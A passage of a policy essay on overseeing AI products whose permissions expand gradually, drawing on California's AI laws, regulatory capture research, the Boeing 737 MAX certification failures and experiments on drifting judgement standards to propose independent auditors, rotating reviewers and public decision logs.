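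The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* favors disclosure and incident reports over approval before release, because this approach leaves room for experiments and lets regulators base later rules on demonstrated risks. This is a strong argument against making a regulator approve every update, but a weaker one against advance plans, which let a firm keep experimenting within limits it proposed. A regulator could require such plans only for changes that a firm can't undo, such as payments and training on stored messages.

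### Who should write the standards

A regulator that approves plans or judges evidence needs some idea of what is good enough, and SB 53 gives little guidance. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill would require developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but it set no particular standards for doing so.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has defended this approach. According to Gallagher, he argues that AI is changing too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards, so technologists should take the lead. Semafor similarly says that laws on testing frontier models go out of date almost immediately. METR's investigation of a single hacking incident used the equivalent of $400,000 in AI tokens, which OpenAI paid for, according to Semafor, and few regulators could afford many investigations of that size.

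*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, calls the problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments risk fixing bad rules in place if they act early and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The report proposes letting firms design their safety practices while public bodies check their claims. Ball, one of its advisers, has since joined OpenAI, and one of its writers has joined Anthropic. These moves are a reason for regulators to seek advice from outside the industry too, though they don't refute the argument.

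The Midas Project objects to letting firms write the rules that auditors will apply to them. Gallagher, writing for the group, agrees with Ball that legislators shouldn't draft technical standards, but argues that an audit against a weak standard proves little. An auditor could truthfully report that Anthropic had followed its thin Frontier Compliance Framework. Gallagher's model is American accounting, where an expert non-profit board writes the standards and a federal regulator supervises the board. Gallagher also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, for the government to set the outcomes and license private bodies to compete in developing ways to achieve them. These bodies might compete by being lenient, so the government would have to check their results and withdraw licences.

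The dispute is therefore more about whether anyone outside the firm should set a minimum standard than about the role of legislators. An expert body can revise detailed tests more quickly than a legislature can, which is a good reason to keep them out of a statute. But the need for speed doesn't justify letting a developer lower its own threshold after a model has failed.

California has started to set up a system for auditing AI. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes two laws signed in September, one on independent organisations that verify AI systems and the other on a state register of auditors. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the register must open by January 2029, and unregistered auditors can't carry out audits covered by the law after that date. OpenAI supported both laws. The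 Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because California might create its own standards while national and international ones were still developing. Registered, independent auditors won't solve Gallagher's problem if they can still only apply the firm's own framework.

Anthropic objects that making people approve every action adds friction without necessarily adding safety, but this applies only to standards that prescribe a method. A regulator can require a result instead. For example, it could require a firm that changes an approval default to show, in an independent test, that the new system stops at least as many dangerous actions as the old one. Auto mode would probably pass this test in coding, and an approval prompt that nobody reads might fail it.

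Some fixed approval rules would still make sense where a single mistake could do severe, permanent harm, as with Claude Code's exception for deleting critical folders. A regulator could treat large payments from the email assistant the same way.

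## How regulators' own standards shift

The wording of a rule against large automatic payments can stay the same while officials change their minds about what counts as large. Their judgement matters even more in vaguer tests, such as whether a change is "material". If their idea of normal shifts with industry practice, they can review every release carefully and still find little to object to.

A simple model shows how a reviewer's standard can shift. Let x be the distance between the email assistant and its launch version, and r the distance that the reviewer regards as normal. Both start at 0. The reviewer objects to a release if x − r is more than 3, and after each release r moves halfway toward x. If every release adds 1 to x, the reviewer sees gaps of 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, which never reach 2. The reviewer therefore never objects, even though the product is 10 points from its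 launch version after ten releases.

In general, the gap approaches s/a, where s is the size of each step and a is the fraction of the gap that r closes after each release. A reviewer who adapts more slowly, with a = 0.2, objects at the fifth release, and one who never adapts objects at the fourth. Nobody has measured a for a real regulator. It should sometimes be above zero, because good evidence that a wider permission is safe is a reason to accept it. Adaptation is a problem when r moves for other reasons, such as lobbying, dependence on the firm or mere familiarity.

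### Capture

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation shifts toward the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. A rule that keeps out competitors can be worth a great deal to a few firms, while each customer loses too little to fight it. One of his tests used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits were looser where farmers had more trucks and where trucks competed less with the railways.

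Stigler's firms want rules that shut out rivals. A firm that is gradually expanding what its product does would rather have weak rules, or strict ones that nobody enforces. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, calls this weakening "corrosive" capture. Carpenter and Moss also complain that people often allege capture with little evidence beyond an outcome that the industry liked. They would require three things:

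1. A defensible account of what the public interest was.
2. Evidence that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest.
3. Evidence that the industry intended this shift and acted in a way that could plausibly have caused it.

If a payments regulator raised the email assistant's spending limit a month after meeting the firm, the meeting alone would not prove regulatory capture. An investigator would also have to show that the lower limit had served the public better, and that the firm's lobbying, rather than a good safety record, probably changed the regulator's mind.

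In the same book, the legal scholar James Kwak describes cultural capture, which is even harder to prove. Officials adopt an industry's views, without needing a bribe or job offer, because they identify with its people, look up to them or move in the same circles. Kwak acknowledges that this is difficult to tell apart from officials finding the industry's arguments convincing.

The evidence on AI is mostly expert opinion about what is happening. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems policymakers work on, and 13 described advocacy such as lobbying. Ten mentioned industry influence over academic research, nine mentioned companies managing the information that reaches officials, and seven mentioned the cultural influence that comes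 with status. The experts worried mainly about missing or weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals at the expense of others. The sample is too small to show how common each kind of influence is, and an expert who has seen a company try to influence a decision may not know whether it succeeded.

More recent papers disagree about what the danger is. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who rush to regulate AI may hand control to the biggest companies, because officials who lack expertise seek it from the firms that have it. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, are more worried about companies escaping regulation. The mechanisms they found most often were attempts to shape public debate and the "elusion of law", which covers both breaking laws and stretching their meaning. This idea of capture is much broader than Carpenter and Moss's,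 since a company can break a law without influencing the regulator.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball doubts that technology firms want regulation as a barrier to competitors, because they have seldom lobbied for it in recent decades. Ball adds that a central AI regulator would also face pressure from groups whose work AI threatens, such as teachers, doctors and lawyers. These groups could push the regulator toward standards that block changes that would benefit the public.

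AI firms probably have the means to influence regulators, but these studies don't show that any particular AI regulator has lowered its standards as a result.

### Dependence: the Boeing 737 MAX

A regulator can also lose its independence because it needs the firm's help. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let employees of aircraft makers do certification work on its behalf, since the makers have more engineers and know their own designs best. For decades this practice coincided with an excellent safety record, so the FAA had little reason to reconsider it.

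In the 2010s Boeing was rushing to compete with a new Airbus. It put larger engines on the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967, and sought approval for the new version as another variant of the same aircraft. This spared airlines the cost of simulator training for their pilots. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added MCAS, software that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail.

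| | Original design | After Boeing's 2016 revision |
|---|---|---|
| When MCAS could act | In rare manoeuvres at high speed | At low speed as well |
| What triggered it | A steep nose angle together with a high g-force | A steep nose angle alone, as measured by one sensor |
| How far it could move the stabilizer each time | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

Barkett and colleagues point out that each change came with an assessment that it was acceptable. The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the revision, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed told investigators that they did not.

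A faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in all.

The House transportation committee's final report on the Boeing 737 MAX (2020) describes how the FAA had come to trust Boeing's word. FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against their own specialists, for example over whether engine debris could cut the rudder cables. In a 2016 internal survey of Boeing employees who did work on the FAA's behalf, 39 percent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if MCAS wasn't fixed. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond to a runaway stabilizer but let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the MAX three days after the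 second crash, by which time China, the European Union and many others had done so.

The FAA's dependence on Boeing doesn't explain everything it missed. In a 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived FAA training officials about what MCAS could do. A jury acquitted one of them, Mark Forkner, of fraud in 2022. A fully independent FAA might also have missed the information Boeing withheld, but its engineers would have had a better chance of finding it if they had done more of the analysis themselves.

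Barkett and colleagues argue that AI oversight already depends on developers in the same way, because the knowledge needed to test the most advanced models comes from building them. An AI regulator may be in a weaker position than the FAA, which could ground an aircraft and had decades of accident investigations to learn from.

### Do reviewers get used to gradual change?

Even reviewers with no ties to a firm might accept more if the firm pushes limits gradually. An experiment in *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) seemed to show this. In the first study, 76 people saw pictures of jars that each held about $10 in pennies, and approved or rejected an estimate of the amount. Like an auditor paid by the client, they gained by approving, earning 4 percent of each estimate they accepted. But there was a 10 percent chance of a check, with a $5 penalty if the estimate was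 off by more than 10 percent.

For half the participants, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. For the others, they rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached the same level. Over the last six rounds, when both groups saw identical inflated estimates, the gradual group approved 52 percent of them and the abrupt group 24 percent. A second study with 74 people found a similar gap, 43 percent against 12 percent. Its participants then estimated some jars themselves and were paid if they were accurate. The gradual group's estimates averaged $11.14 and the abrupt group's $10.23, which suggests that the gradual group had partly lost its sense of what $10 looked like.

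A regulator should not rely on these results. According to Many Co-Authors, a project in which Francesca Gino's collaborators report on their joint papers, Gino helped collect the data for all four studies in the paper. Max Bazerman, the only co-author, never had the raw data and doesn't have the data needed to reproduce the results. In February 2025, Bazerman wrote that a direct replication had failed to confirm a representative study and that he no longer stood by the paper's claims.

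Harvard investigated Gino over other work. Its report concluded that she "committed research misconduct intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly" in four papers, as The Atlantic reported, and the university revoked her tenure in 2025. Gino denies wrongdoing. In November 2026 a federal judge ruled for Harvard on all eight claims in her lawsuit without deciding whether she had committed misconduct (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*). She has asked the judge to reconsider the ruling on one claim (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*). The disputed papers appeared between 2012 and 2020, so Harvard's findings don't cover the 2009 experiment. One failed replication doesn't prove the effect is false, but it leaves no good reason to believe these particular numbers.

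Better evidence exists for a related effect, in which people broaden a category as examples of it become rarer. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) tested this in seven studies, reported in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, and published their data. In the first study, 21 students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, and decided whether each was blue. As blue dots became rarer, the students started to call some purple dots blue. In another study, participants judged 240 proposals as if they were on a research ethics board. When unethical proposals became rarer, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

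The category widens as examples become scarce. A regulator that had cleaned up an industry might begin to treat trivial changes as violations, and firms could fairly complain. The opposite case matters more for boundary pushing, because reviewers may stop objecting to borderline cases if serious overreach becomes common. Levari and colleagues found that people called fewer dots blue when blue dots became more common, but they tested this direction only with dots.

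Feedback can reverse the effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the blue-dot task online and analysed results from 51 people. When the computer told participants after each answer whether they were right, they called fewer dots blue as blue dots became rare. They could still tell the colours apart as well as before, but a dot had to be bluer before they called it blue.

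| Examples become | Feedback after each answer | Effect on the category |
|---|---|---|
| Rarer | No | It widens, so more borderline cases count. |
| More common | No | It narrows, so fewer borderline cases count. |
| Rarer | Yes | It narrows, so fewer borderline cases count. |

Real regulators probably get lopsided feedback. A firm will complain within days if an official wrongly blocks a release, whereas a wrong approval may go unnoticed for years. If officials respond like Lyu's participants, frequent complaints about false alarms could make them more lenient. This is a guess based on a laboratory task of judging dots, and officials, unlike the participants, can consult written criteria and earlier decisions.

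### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

The best evidence concerns who chooses and pays the assessor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. In the second year, the researchers also paid these auditors for accuracy. The auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

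The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of the funding. A second auditor can also check whether a pollution reading is correct, but there is no comparable correct answer to whether an AI assistant should be allowed to pay bills. Still, the experiment is a strong reason not to let an AI firm choose and pay its own assessor, as Facebook did with PwC. An industry levy paid into a common fund would keep the cost on the firms without letting any of them choose its assessor.

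Barkett and colleagues likewise recommend evaluators who are not funded by the firms they assess. They also suggest an AI counterpart to the National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the FAA and publishes its findings. Such a body could expose a lenient regulator, but if it investigated only accidents, it would not examine an expansion until someone had been hurt.

Rotating reviewers has some indirect support. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, studied American banks that state and federal supervisors examine in turn on a fixed schedule. The federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often. The state supervisors' leniency seemed to come partly from greater concern for the local economy, and the study found no sign that it came from hopes of getting jobs in banking. Alternating two agencies can reveal that one has a looser standard,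 but not which standard is right.

Rotating staff within one agency is less promising by itself. A new reviewer has no friends at the email firm, but may take the current product as the starting point because they never saw the launch version. Rotation could then speed up the shift it was supposed to prevent, unless the new reviewer begins with the baseline record.

That problem is a reason to add a second panel that sees only the launch version, the current version and the current safety evidence, and knows nothing about the steps between. Nobody seems to have tested this with regulators. It may work better than telling them to be consistent, because participants in experiments by Levari and colleagues shifted their standards even when the researchers told them to hold steady and paid them for doing so. An international panel that reviewed the 737 MAX in 2019 made a similar recommendation,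 that authorities assess every change to an aircraft by its effect on the whole aircraft.

If the usual reviewers accept the email assistant and the second panel refuses it, the regulator still has to find out why. The usual reviewers may have become too comfortable, or may know something useful that the panel doesn't. The panel's members also encounter AI products every day, so their idea of normal will have shifted since launch. Blind rescoring of old cases, already useful for checking the scoring scale, can measure that shift too. If reviewers rejected 12 of 20 cases in the first year and only 7 of the same cases three years later, they should have to explain what evidence changed their minds.

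A public log of decisions not to act has the least evidence behind it, but it would cost little. Each entry could record the change, how far the product has moved from its baseline in total, the reasons for not acting, any staff objections and a date for review. The FAA's estimate of 15 further crashes became public only when the House committee released it in December 2019, a year after the FAA made it. If the FAA had published the estimate and its reasons for letting the plane fly, airlines and foreign regulators could have challenged the decision before the second crash.

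A firm could use a regulator's log of its decisions to cite each unopposed step as a precedent for the next, or to learn how far it can go without a response. The regulator can withhold the exact thresholds for a time, and should state in each entry that a decision not to act is not an approval and doesn't change the baseline.
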